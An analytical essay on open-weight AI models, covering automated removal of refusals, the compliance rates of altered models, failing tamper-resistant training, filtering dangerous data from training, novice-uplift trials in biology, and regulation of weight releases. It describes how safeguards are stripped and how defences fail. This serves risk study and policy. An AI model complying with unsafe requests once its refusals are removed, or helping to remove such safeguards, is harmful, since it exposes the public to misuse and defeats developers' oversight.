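The work used to take a good understanding of what happens inside a network. In November 2025 a developer released a program that automated it, which is the "turnkey" route Collins described. Before then, makers had published about 89 original models a month. Over the next four and a half months they published about 338 a month, and the number of makers rose from roughly 640 to 1,055. People who used the program made an average of 4.6 models each, compared with 2.1 for users of one common kind of fine-tuning.

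The program explains only part of the rise. It accounted for about 54 per cent of new originals in early 2026, and the roughly 150 a month not attributed to it were still well above the old total. Some of those may also have been made with the program, because about a fifth of all originals have no information about the method.

Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that this used to require a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory, but that anybody with internet access and a $400 laptop could now do it. That probably exaggerates the change. Several hundred makers were at work before the program existed, and most of them were probably not senior staff at leading laboratories. A $400 laptop can also handle only small models, though many people want those. Of the repositories that Garcia and colleagues found, 41 per cent held models with between 3 and 8 billion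 parameters.

### How quickly they appear, and how many people use them

Garcia and colleagues did not measure how soon after a release the first altered version appears. Their closest figure is that one maker altered models from 72 families in 79 days. Some of those families may have been out for months, so the figure shows how fast one person can work, not how long a new release stays unaltered. Still, at that pace, a popular model of modest size is unlikely to stay unaltered for long.

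Downloads are concentrated among a few providers. Sokhansanj found that the top 5 per cent of providers accounted for over 60 per cent of downloads, and the top 20 per cent for nearly 86 per cent. It is hard to estimate the number of users from downloads because Hugging Face does not publish figures for individual people. Someone may download the same file again on a new machine, or download it once and pass it on to many others.

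Garcia and colleagues found another indication of use in 1,643 software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that rely on altered models. About 30 new projects appeared each month in mid-2024, and 140 to 188 each month by late 2025. Growth sped up in mid-2025, when an easier way to install ready-made copies became available and before anyone had automated the alteration. Thirty per cent of the projects used the same family of altered models. Application developers had apparently lacked files that were easy to install, and more altered models would not have helped them much.

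The language model that sorted the projects classed 25 per cent as openly malicious, with purposes such as fraud or writing malware. The other 75 per cent could serve either harmful or legitimate ends. Schwartz mentioned cybersecurity research and catching criminals as legitimate uses, and another researcher told NPR that police might use an altered model to simulate a terrorist attack. Evidence of actual harm is mostly anecdotal, because people run these models on their own computers, where developers cannot see their prompts.

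### Why removing is easier than instilling

Someone who removes a model's refusals wants to change one behavior and leave everything else alone. This is a narrower goal than that of training on human preferences, which tries to improve answers to every kind of question without a complete description of a good answer. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) quote an earlier finding that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities the model already has. On that view, a model that refuses a chemistry question still contains the knowledge needed to answer it, and a small change is enough to bring it out.

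People can even weaken safety training by accident, whereas it seems very unlikely that anyone would produce a good general assistant that way. Several studies cited by O'Brien and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless material can undo a model's safeguards. A company that adapts a chat model to its own documents may end up with one that refuses less.

Someone who removes a model's safety training can also tell immediately whether it worked, because anyone can recognise a refusal. Sokhansanj put unsafe requests to 20 altered models, which complied 80.0 per cent of the time on average, compared with 19.2 per cent for unmodified models. Some altered models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as models with 70 billion. The removal was often incomplete, but a user who meets a refusal can try another model.

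Most of the skill that goes into an altered model comes from its original developer. Meta and Alibaba paid for the failed runs, the data and the engineers who understood both. Someone who alters Llama or Qwen benefits from that work without needing to know how it was done.

Finally, the work has to succeed only once for each model. Other people repackaged one maker's 192 originals into about 1,800 copies. One of the largest repackaging accounts, with 936 copies, has disappeared from Hugging Face, but Garcia and colleagues say copies made from its files remain in circulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that nobody can recall weights once the public has downloaded them. The average person's skill is therefore almost irrelevant. Even if removal took an expert a month, one willing expert could still supply everyone. The main effects would be a delay after each release and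 a shortage of altered versions of unpopular models.

Some open-weight models have little safety training to remove. The British and American governments' AI testing institutes evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K3 and reported through NIST, the US standards agency, that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking.

### What a model still lacks without its refusals

Earlier research reviewed by Sokhansanj found that removing refusals only slightly reduces a model's general ability. Choosing a small or heavily compressed model probably reduces it more. But removing refusals doesn't give a model new abilities, so an attacker might want to train it further for a dangerous task.

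Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested how far such training could go. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, first made a version that refused almost no unsafe requests and did as well as the original on general tests. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed the attacker was a technically expert group with a good training system and a computing budget of perhaps millions of dollars, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

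The team had advantages that few attackers could match. It used the system OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models, and data from earlier internal projects. Wallace and colleagues say that a novice would probably lack the expertise to assemble some of the data.

Even so, the trained models were not much better than existing ones. In biology, the trained model did slightly better than OpenAI's closed model o3 on one internal test and worse on the others, and the two were about equal on tests run with the biosecurity group SecureBio. In hacking, every version of gpt-oss scored below o3 or level with it, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its high-risk threshold, and the findings contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss.

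The study gives only weak support for the idea that expertise makes a large difference and that ordinary altered models are therefore much less dangerous than expertly trained ones. Most of the improvement in biology came from ending the refusals and from training the model to use a web browser. In hacking, the original model had never refused the test tasks, and the specialist training made no clear difference. For gpt-oss, then, expert training seems to have added fairly little to what the model could do once it complied.

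Wallace and colleagues expected more training to bring only targeted gains because OpenAI had already given gpt-oss extensive reinforcement learning. An expert attacker might be able to improve a model more if its developer had done less of this training. They also admit that their training data were limited and their tools simple, and that a better effort might have achieved more. They did not fine-tune rival open models in the same way, so the study does not show how those models would have compared at their most dangerous.

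### Training that resists tampering

Developers would like to release models whose safety training survives later changes, and researchers have tried several post-training methods to achieve this. One method, circuit breaking, trains the model so that its internal processing of harmful topics is scrambled while its handling of other topics stays the same. An attacker who gets past the model's refusal should then get nothing useful from it.

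These methods have not held up well. O'Brien and colleagues report that other researchers could consistently undo them within several hundred training steps (a step is one update of the weights), and often far fewer. When O'Brien's team tested circuit breaking, it quickly lost its effect even when they trained the model on unrelated, harmless text. They left out one well-known alternative because it took a lot of compute, was delicate, and in earlier tests had damaged the model's fluency while providing only limited resistance to fine-tuning.

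*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) accepts that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. The practical aim is therefore to make removing them burdensome. This is reasonable if every attacker has to do the work personally. It is less useful when one person can publish a modified model for everyone else to use, unless the work is so burdensome that nobody who would publish the result is willing to do it.

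### Leaving dangerous material out

The *Deep Ignorance* study tried to prevent a model from learning the dangerous material at all. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. For some models, they first removed biology documents that might help someone make a weapon. A simple search flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. In one version, the team discarded all the flagged documents, about 8 to 9 per cent of the collection. In another, they used a small language model to recheck some of them and restored those it classified as harmless. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training.

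The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but much worse on questions about the missing topics. When they weren't shown a list of possible answers to compare, they scored no better than chance. To simulate an attack, the team then trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. The filtering still held up after 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as the post-training defences had lasted.

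That is a strong result against a fairly modest attack. The retraining took about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost perhaps $100 to rent at $3 an hour each. The attacker in OpenAI's study had a budget thousands of times larger. The filtered models were also small by current standards, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from fewer examples, would need more extensive filtering. They also note that the filter discarded many harmless documents.

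OpenAI's results with filtering were less encouraging. When training gpt-oss, it cut several collections of biological text to about half their usual share. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss and o4-mini to stop refusing, then compared them. o4-mini is a closed model of similar general ability whose training had included the full amount of this text. They found no substantial difference in biology. The two studies are compatible, because halving the text still leaves a great deal of it, and important facts tend to appear in many documents. Casper and colleagues infer from the contrast that the effectiveness of filtering may depend heavily on how developers do it.

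They also think it matters what a developer leaves out of the training data. In the research they review, removing a whole scientific field gave lasting protection, whereas removing toxic language or very narrow topics did not. Adding falsehoods does not seem to help either. When O'Brien and colleagues mixed incorrect biology into the training text, the filtered models often scored higher on the dangerous topics, possibly because they had learned to exploit the tests.

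### Kimi K3.1 Pro and hacking

Moonshot AI applied the same idea to hacking in October 2026. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the company noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as this training went on. The company traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both for the open release but kept the ordinary programming tasks.

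Moonshot then measured the effect by asking models to write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in real software. The table also includes two other open models' scores on the same test, which Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Tasks solved (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0 |
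| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the security material | 90.5 |

The omission doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But it reduced the new model's gain over K3 by only about a sixth, from 57.2 to 47.7 points.

One reason is that K3.1 Pro started from K3, which could already solve a third of the tasks, whereas the models in *Deep Ignorance* had never seen the material at any stage. A more important reason may be that hacking overlaps so much with ordinary programming. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss failed their hacking tests mostly because of general weaknesses: it managed its time badly, struggled with its tools and gave up too soon on promising approaches. A developer who fixes these weaknesses to sell a better programming assistant will also make the model better at hacking, even without teaching it to hack. Casper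 and colleagues list this as an open problem, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes Moonshot's aim not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The company defended the release by saying that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, and that open models help defenders check old software that few people examine. Maier takes this defence seriously but replies that 81 per cent is a high score for a model anyone can download.

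The problem with Moonshot's principle is that every developer can follow it while the general level of capability keeps rising. K3.1 Pro scored below a rival open model, yet it solved more than twice as many tasks as Moonshot's previous release. In 2025, Wallace and colleagues justified releasing gpt-oss partly by comparing it with existing open models, but they warned that a series of releases could each add little and together reach a dangerous level. They therefore advised developers to consider the absolute risk as well.

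### What omission asks of an attacker

Removing a model's refusals is easier than teaching it knowledge it lacks. To teach it, an attacker has to find suitable material, train the model on it without damaging the model, and judge whether the model has learned it. These are the skills that made RLHF and DeepSeek's methods slow to reproduce. Leaving knowledge out of a model therefore makes an attack harder than training the model to refuse does.

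How hard it is to teach a model something left out of its training depends on the subject. A program can confirm that an attack on a piece of software has succeeded, which gives someone teaching a model to hack a clear target, and AI agents can already train models toward such targets fairly well. Dangerous biology is harder to teach because no program can confirm that a laboratory procedure works. It is also easier to separate from the rest of what a model needs to know. For both reasons, omitting the subject from training probably delays misuse longer in biology than in hacking.

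Critics can reply that an attacker need not teach the model anything permanent. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer to each question, the models used it well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but every defence they tried failed when they combined such passages with further training. O'Brien and colleagues answer that a person who can find the right passage could read it without the model, so the model adds little. That seems right for a single fact in a readable document, but it is less convincing when the useful passages are scattered across hundreds of technical papers that the attacker does not understand, because a capable model could do much of the finding and explaining.

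The attacker can also choose a different model. Moonshot's omission does not affect DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which scored higher on Moonshot's own test, and people can still use unfiltered models they saved before a filtered release. Those older models will fall behind the best new ones, but they may still be good enough for the attacker's task.

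## Biological weapons: whether a model can replace laboratory skill

A model that answers every question about dangerous biology is useful only to someone who can carry out the answers. Unlike someone who asks for malicious software, someone who asks about a pathogen still has to handle living material, which can die, change or become contaminated. Researchers were arguing about how much skill this takes before chatbots existed. Language models have made the argument more urgent because they can coach a beginner as well as supply information.

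### Programmes that had the recipe

Kathleen Vogel studies the social side of weapons science. According to Patel's account of her 2013 talk on her book *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?*, she argued that analysts of biological weapons concentrate on codified knowledge and forget the tacit knowledge that goes with it. Her close collaborator Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley made a detailed historical case for the same view. *Barriers to bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) argued that such intangible factors hold back small and secret programmes as well as large ones. For a 2014 book with the same main title, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley spent two years in Kazakhstan studying the Soviet programme and interviewed former Soviet and American weapons scientists.

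One of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's main examples in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* is a Soviet anthrax weapon. Scientists at a Russian institute designed it, and a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan received samples and extensive protocols. She writes that the factory still took five years to produce the weapon. Its staff could not fill the gaps in the protocols until a team from the institute came to work beside them. They also needed three years of experiments to adapt the process to their own plant, staff and local conditions, and the weapon they produced differed from the original.

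The gaps in the protocols resemble the trouble that the laser builders had, and visits from experts solved both problems. The three years of adaptation were different, because experiments were still necessary even with help from the designers, who knew more about this weapon than anyone else. This was apparently because nobody knew in advance what the new site would require. A language model could not have supplied that information either, though it might have suggested which experiments to try first.

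Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also thinks that a team has "communal knowledge", which no single member fully has and which tends to disappear when the team splits up. She applies this to Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released a nerve agent in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The cult had money and a stable base, but its attempts to develop several biological weapons all failed. It lost some of its know-how when it moved its work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security. Secrecy generally makes learning harder, because covert programmes tend to choose people for their loyalty and organize the work to avoid detection.

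These programmes had other problems besides missing skill. Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) discuss the 2014 book with its author in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, and describe political interference, rivalry and faked results in the Soviet programme. One reviewer, Alexander Montgomery, wondered how such a badly run programme had produced anything useful. He concluded that its failure to make genetically engineered weapons was a poor test of whether others could.

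Another reviewer, Jacques Hymans, objected that the book never clearly defines success. Anthrax leaked from a Soviet plant at Sverdlovsk in 1979, and Hymans thought it might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had blown towards the town. The book still dates large-scale testing of the anthrax weapon to the late 1980s. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that the leak was an accident, and that a working weapon must be able to cause mass casualties when someone delivers it.

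Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's definition suits a military planner, but Hymans has the stronger argument about terrorism, because a group that wants to kill people at random does not need a weapon that would satisfy an army. The history is good evidence that reliable mass-casualty weapons are hard to make, even for states, but it is weaker evidence about cruder attacks. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley left out the salmonella attack by a religious group in Oregon, for example, because its effects were local.

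### The case that the barrier is overstated

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper from the research organization RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments give too much weight to tacit knowledge. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who made explosives in 2011 without formal expertise, and earlier efforts to document how scientists construct viruses. From these cases they derive "elements of success", such as obtaining materials and performing procedures, which a model can describe in words.

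Brent and McKelvey then questioned three models from 2024 about producing a known virus and judged that all three, including the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, gave accurate guidance.

The Norwegian case shows that a determined amateur can succeed at a technical task that many people would expect to need training. But one success is weak evidence of how likely amateurs are to succeed, and explosives are more predictable than living organisms. The conversations with the models only tested what the models could explain, not what a beginner could do with the explanation.

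A better argument for the critics is that a model, unlike a written protocol, can answer follow-up questions and provide information the user did not know to ask for. This directly addresses mismatched salience. One hypothesis about Aum Shinrikyo is that its chief biologist, who had a doctorate in virology, misunderstood something basic about the bacterium he was working with. If so, a competent assistant might have easily corrected him.

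Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that AI-generated instructions can contain critical errors, and that inexperienced users cannot recognize them. She adds that even correct instructions do not give the reader laboratory skill or the ability to adjust to local conditions.

### What is in dispute

Some of this disagreement is about what "tacit" means. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), a set of written questions for testing models on dangerous subjects, counts knowing how to troubleshoot an experiment as a type of tacit knowledge. If a written answer can convey that knowledge, it is at most what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley complains that analysts who define tacit knowledge as a collection of laboratory tips make the barrier look easy to remove. Brent and McKelvey define tacit knowledge as skill that people cannot easily put into words, but they argue that instructions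 in words are enough to do the work.

Both sides could agree that laboratories have many unwritten tips, that people could write most of them down, and that a model could pass them on. The name given to these tips does not affect how many people could build a weapon.

The two sides also disagree on three factual questions: whether a beginner can spot bad advice, how much practice a person still needs after hearing everything an expert could say, and how much of the task a conversation with a model covers. On the third, Brent and McKelvey's main test concerned making a virus, while Ben Ouagrham-Gormley stresses that producing an agent in quantity, keeping it stable and delivering it take different skills. Researchers can study the first two questions safely by putting beginners in a laboratory with harmless materials, but nobody could responsibly run a realistic experiment on the third.

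### A trial with 153 beginners

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment from June to August 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The models were the best then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

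Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence but involved no dangerous virus. Their only training was in safety and how to use a language model. They received goals but no protocols, and had to pick the right materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

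The main outcome was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the harmless virus.

| Outcome | Models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

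The difference on the core tasks was not statistically significant (P = 0.759). The difference in growing cells was just short of significance for the whole group (P = 0.059) but significant among regular attenders (P = 0.025). People with models also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. In an exploratory analysis by Hong and colleagues, they were ahead at 21 of the 22 procedural steps tracked.

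So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them, but only 6.6 per cent of the internet group succeeded. At that rate, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate to about 12 per cent. So even if models had nearly doubled the number of people who finished, the difference would probably not have been statistically significant.

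After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks to get a more sensitive estimate. They estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models probably gave a modest benefit, though they may have given none, and a very large benefit is unlikely.

The details give each side some support. Growing cells was expected to be hard for beginners because it depends on clean technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, skills that people traditionally learn from a mentor. More than half of the internet group managed it without one. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, so videos may replace some of the contact with a mentor that a written protocol cannot.

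DNA assembly went badly because, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would expect, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials. People who used them asked for materials sooner than the internet group but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. But the information they lacked was the kind that people can write down, so in this task, at least, the trial seems to have shown the models' mistakes more than the limits of written knowledge.

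### From mid-2025 models to late 2026

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), reports a much larger effect in computer-based work. Beginners with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet. The models often did better alone than when beginners used them, so the beginners were not making full use of them. Hong and colleagues saw signs of the same problem, since participants who used the models more did not do better at growing cells.

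These findings suggest that only part of the null result is likely to last. Newer models should make fewer mistakes about sequences and materials, and an assistant that asks for photographs and checks each step would depend less on the user's skill in asking questions. Better models will do less to speed up hands-on practice. Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. The trial is better evidence that test scores can overstate practical help than that the models of late 2026 give little help.

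*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found that the public models of the time did not meaningfully increase the risk of an attack beyond what the internet already allowed. Anthropic now takes a different view of its own models. It defines two thresholds, largely by the human expertise a model could supply. A model with CB-1 capabilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. A model with CB-2 capabilities could do the work of the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

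In June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but judged that it fell short of CB-2, the higher threshold. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty". By then it had revised the threshold for new weapons, according to its *Risk Report* (2026), so the two judgements may not use quite the same standard. In November it concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

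These judgements do not contradict Hong and colleagues, because the models are about a year newer than those in the trial, and the trial was too small to rule out meaningful help even from the older ones. But the judgements are a company's opinions about its own products, based on evaluations that may overstate or understate how much the models would help in a laboratory. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that the conclusion depended heavily on evaluations that take a lot of human work. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of dated from May.

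Anthropic has acted as if the risk is real. It blocked almost all biology questions when it launched Fable 5, the general-access version of the same model (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Organizations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for the version with fewer restrictions (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Both measures depend on keeping the weights private.

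### Whom a skill barrier stops

The remaining barrier gives the most protection against a person working alone without laboratory experience. About 94 per cent of the participants in the trial failed to complete the core tasks, although they had a working laboratory, suitable materials and no need to hide. Someone starting from nothing would have to obtain the laboratory and materials, work without being detected, and complete the later stages that the trial left out. Still, nine beginners finished the core tasks, five of them without a language model. A low success rate would be less reassuring if many thousands of people tried.

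A group like Aum Shinrikyo, with money and some scientists, gets more from a model. The model could correct the group's misunderstandings and make it less dependent on one badly chosen expert. The group would still have to practise, adapt methods to its own laboratory and keep a team together in secret. These requirements would probably slow it considerably, but Aum had much poorer sources of advice, so its failure is not strong evidence that a similar group would fail today.

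Trained scientists and state programmes already have most of the skill that beginners lack. A model can fill a gap in their knowledge of a neighbouring speciality or save them months of reading, and they can recognize its mistakes. Participants in a discussion reported by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) distinguished between general models, which give more people access to dangerous knowledge, and specialized biological tools, which may increase what experts can do. A shortage of laboratory skill protects mainly against the danger from general models.

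In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases of worrying biological research with Claude. Scientists were responsible for them, according to *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), and some of the scientists belonged to state-backed groups, according to *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026). The research could have supported weapons development, but that does not prove anyone intended it to. The sample is also small, and it is unrepresentative because a company may notice expert questions more easily than clumsy ones. Still, these cases are a reason not to judge the danger only by what beginners can do.

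Montgomery suggested in the roundtable that if biological weapons are so hard to make, governments might let hostile groups waste their effort on them. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, whose own work had done much to show how hard they are to make, rejected the idea because "what is unachievable in one context may be achievable in another", and because leaving a group undisturbed gives it the stability it needs to learn.

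## What the evidence means for rules on open-weight models

A government that regulates the release of model weights has to judge in advance who will be able to misuse them. Those who favour open release rely on the history of lasers, bombs and biological weapons, which suggests that few people will. Supporters of restrictions point to PCR kits, training libraries and models altered to stop refusing, whose history suggests that many people eventually will.

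### Why scarce skill favours release

The case for release rests on examples such as the Soviet bomb designers and the staff of the anthrax factory at Stepnogorsk, who had the instructions and still needed years. If a weapon takes skill that no file contains, an attacker who downloads a model still has most of the work to do, and a novice can't do it. State programmes and trained scientists already have much of the skill, so they have little need for the model. On this argument, a release adds little danger.

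Researchers need the weights for work they cannot do with closed models. In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) reviewed about 550 papers that mentioned one of eight families of open models. In 258 of them, the researchers had needed the weights. Miller and colleagues compared these with 137 papers that used closed models, and sorted the work into eight kinds of use. Five were possible only with the weights, including compressing a model, merging it with another and training it further on general text. Fine-tuning a model and examining its internal workings also mostly required the weights. Prompting, which means giving a model input and studying the output, was the only use that did not, and it was almost all that researchers did with closed models.

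Open weights also let scientists repeat an experiment years later, whereas findings about a closed model become impossible to check if the company retires it. Some of the research makes people safer. Casper and colleagues mention independent safety studies that became possible when DeepSeek released R1, and security firms have used open models to build attack-detection tools.

The count by Miller and colleagues shows that researchers use open weights, but not how valuable their findings were. They also accept that closed developers could in theory give researchers much deeper access, though commercial secrecy discourages it. The larger gap in the case for release concerns groups whose skill falls between that of novices and experts, such as Aum Shinrikyo. These groups might be able to use a model they could never have built.

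### Why packaging favours restriction

Supporters of restriction point to skills that turned into products. PCR became a kit and a machine, and a developer automated the removal of refusals. A company decides only once whether to publish a model, and it can consider only the skill people have at the time, but the file stays available while the tools improve. Supporters conclude that a company should judge a release by what its most capable user could do with it, because that user can pass the result on to everyone else.

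Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company updated its closed model GPT-4o, learned from outside testing that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and went back to the old one. It could not recall the open-weight gpt-oss in this way, and the larger version of that model had more than 3 million downloads a month. Removing a file from Hugging Face would not help much, because models can also be shared elsewhere. The French company Mistral released one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central control.

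Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have already become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Producing this material is itself harmful, so the offender needs no laboratory or further skill. This evidence of existing harm supports restriction better than any forecast about weapons, but it concerns image models, and language models may pose a different kind of danger.

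Judging a release by what its most capable user could do with it would not necessarily rule out every release. OpenAI applied roughly this standard to gpt-oss and still released it. In practice, though, few small developers could afford such a test.

The two sides can agree on the history and still disagree about what an attacker has left to do after downloading a model. If the remaining work happens on a computer, as in hacking, somebody can probably turn it into software that others can use. Software can also provide guidance on work with living cells or enriched uranium, but it cannot complete that work.

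### Counting the people who could misuse a release

A simple calculation shows how much depends on skill. Suppose that

N = A × h × s

where A is the number of people with access to the weights, h is the share of them with suitable hardware, s is the share with the necessary skill, and N is the number able to misuse the release. With a million downloaders, 10 per cent with hardware and 1 per cent with skill, N is 1,000. If somebody then publishes a tool that lifts the share with skill to 50 per cent, N becomes 50,000, although the weights have not changed.

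The figures are invented, and the formula can be wrong in either direction. It multiplies the two shares as if skill and hardware were unrelated, but people who know how to train models are more likely to have the equipment. If half of the 10,000 skilled people have it, N starts at 5,000. N can never exceed 100,000, the number of people with hardware, so the tool can multiply N by at most 20 instead of 50.

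The formula also treats everyone as working alone. Suppose each of the original 1,000 capable people has a 0.5 per cent chance of publishing an altered model, and they decide independently. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

With 100 capable people, the chance that at least one publishes is about 39 per cent, and with 10 it is about 5 per cent. Scarcity therefore protects the public only if the skill is very rare or nearly everyone who has it keeps the results private. Once one person publishes, all 100,000 people with hardware can use the file, whatever the value of s. People have already published models altered to stop refusing requests.

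Defenders of open release can answer that the formula leaves out intent. If one in 10,000 of the people able to misuse a model wants to do serious harm, 1,000 such people would include 0.1 attackers on average, and 50,000 would include 5. If four of those five could have done the same harm with an older model, the release adds only one attacker. Building a biological weapon also takes laboratory skill, which a tool for altering models does not improve.

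Those corrections make the numbers smaller, but a count of attackers doesn't measure how much damage each can do. One group with several scientists may be more dangerous than a thousand people who want to write fraudulent emails. Nobody knows what share of people intend harm, or whether skilled people are more or less likely to.

### Waiting for evidence

In 2024 the US government considered both arguments and chose neither. President Biden had asked for advice on models with public weights, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, responded with *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). The agency looked only at marginal risk, the danger that an open release adds to what already exists. A risk counted only if it was greater than the risk from closed models, other technology such as search engines,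 and open models that people could already download.

NTIA accepted a premise about skill from each side. It said that customizing a model takes "significantly less technical knowledge" than training one, and that attackers can remove a model's safeguards and share the result. But it also said that information may not be the highest barrier to chemical or biological weapons, because making the material still takes expertise and equipment. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act.

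Part of the plan was to treat the best closed models as an early warning, since open models tend to match them within months or years. NTIA itself acknowledged that without better research and monitoring, evidence of a danger might appear only after somebody had released a dangerous model. It also warned that releasing an unsafe model isn't wise just because another one already exists, a point that people who use the marginal test sometimes forget.

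The study left out models with fewer than 10 billion parameters because Biden's order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, defined the subject that way. The omission looks larger now because many of the altered models in circulation are below that size.

The Trump administration's policy, *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025), favored release. It left the choice "fundamentally up to the developer" and called on the government to support open models, partly because they could become worldwide standards. Under the plan, institutions with federal research money would also buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and verify their customers. This combination fits the case for release quite well, because if laboratory work is the bottleneck, a government can leave the model open and control access to laboratory supplies. The same approach does little about hacking, which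 requires no comparable supplies.

### Rules that measure computing power

The European Union's AI Act puts most of the burden on the original developer. It presumes that a general-purpose model may pose a "systemic risk" if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Developers of open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation duties, but only for models below the threshold.

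Someone who modifies a model can also take on a developer's duties. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, this generally happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model of fixed size, computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of training tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so a third would be 5.2 trillion. A set of 5,000 examples with 500 tokens each, which could be enough to weaken the model's refusals, contains 2.5 million tokens. Reaching the threshold would take about two million times as much training.

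Teaching a model knowledge it lacks takes more training, but still far less than the threshold. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models using about 0.05 per cent as many tokens as the original training.

The threshold is a sensible way to assign paperwork, since a hospital that adapts a model to its own notes should not have to document how Meta built it. But it would catch almost nobody who misuses a model, and someone who alters one to commit fraud is unlikely to file documents anyway. The EU instead relies on the first developer to anticipate what others will do with a model. Developers who follow its voluntary code of practice are expected to test a model about as hard as realistic misusers would. The test therefore explicitly takes skill into account, but people can still disagree about whether the realistic misuser is a typical downloader or the expert whose altered file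 the typical downloader will use.

The United States has applied a computing threshold to hardware. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November, covers data centres anywhere in the world that rent out advanced chips. Exporters need a licence to supply a data centre with these chips if they know it will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

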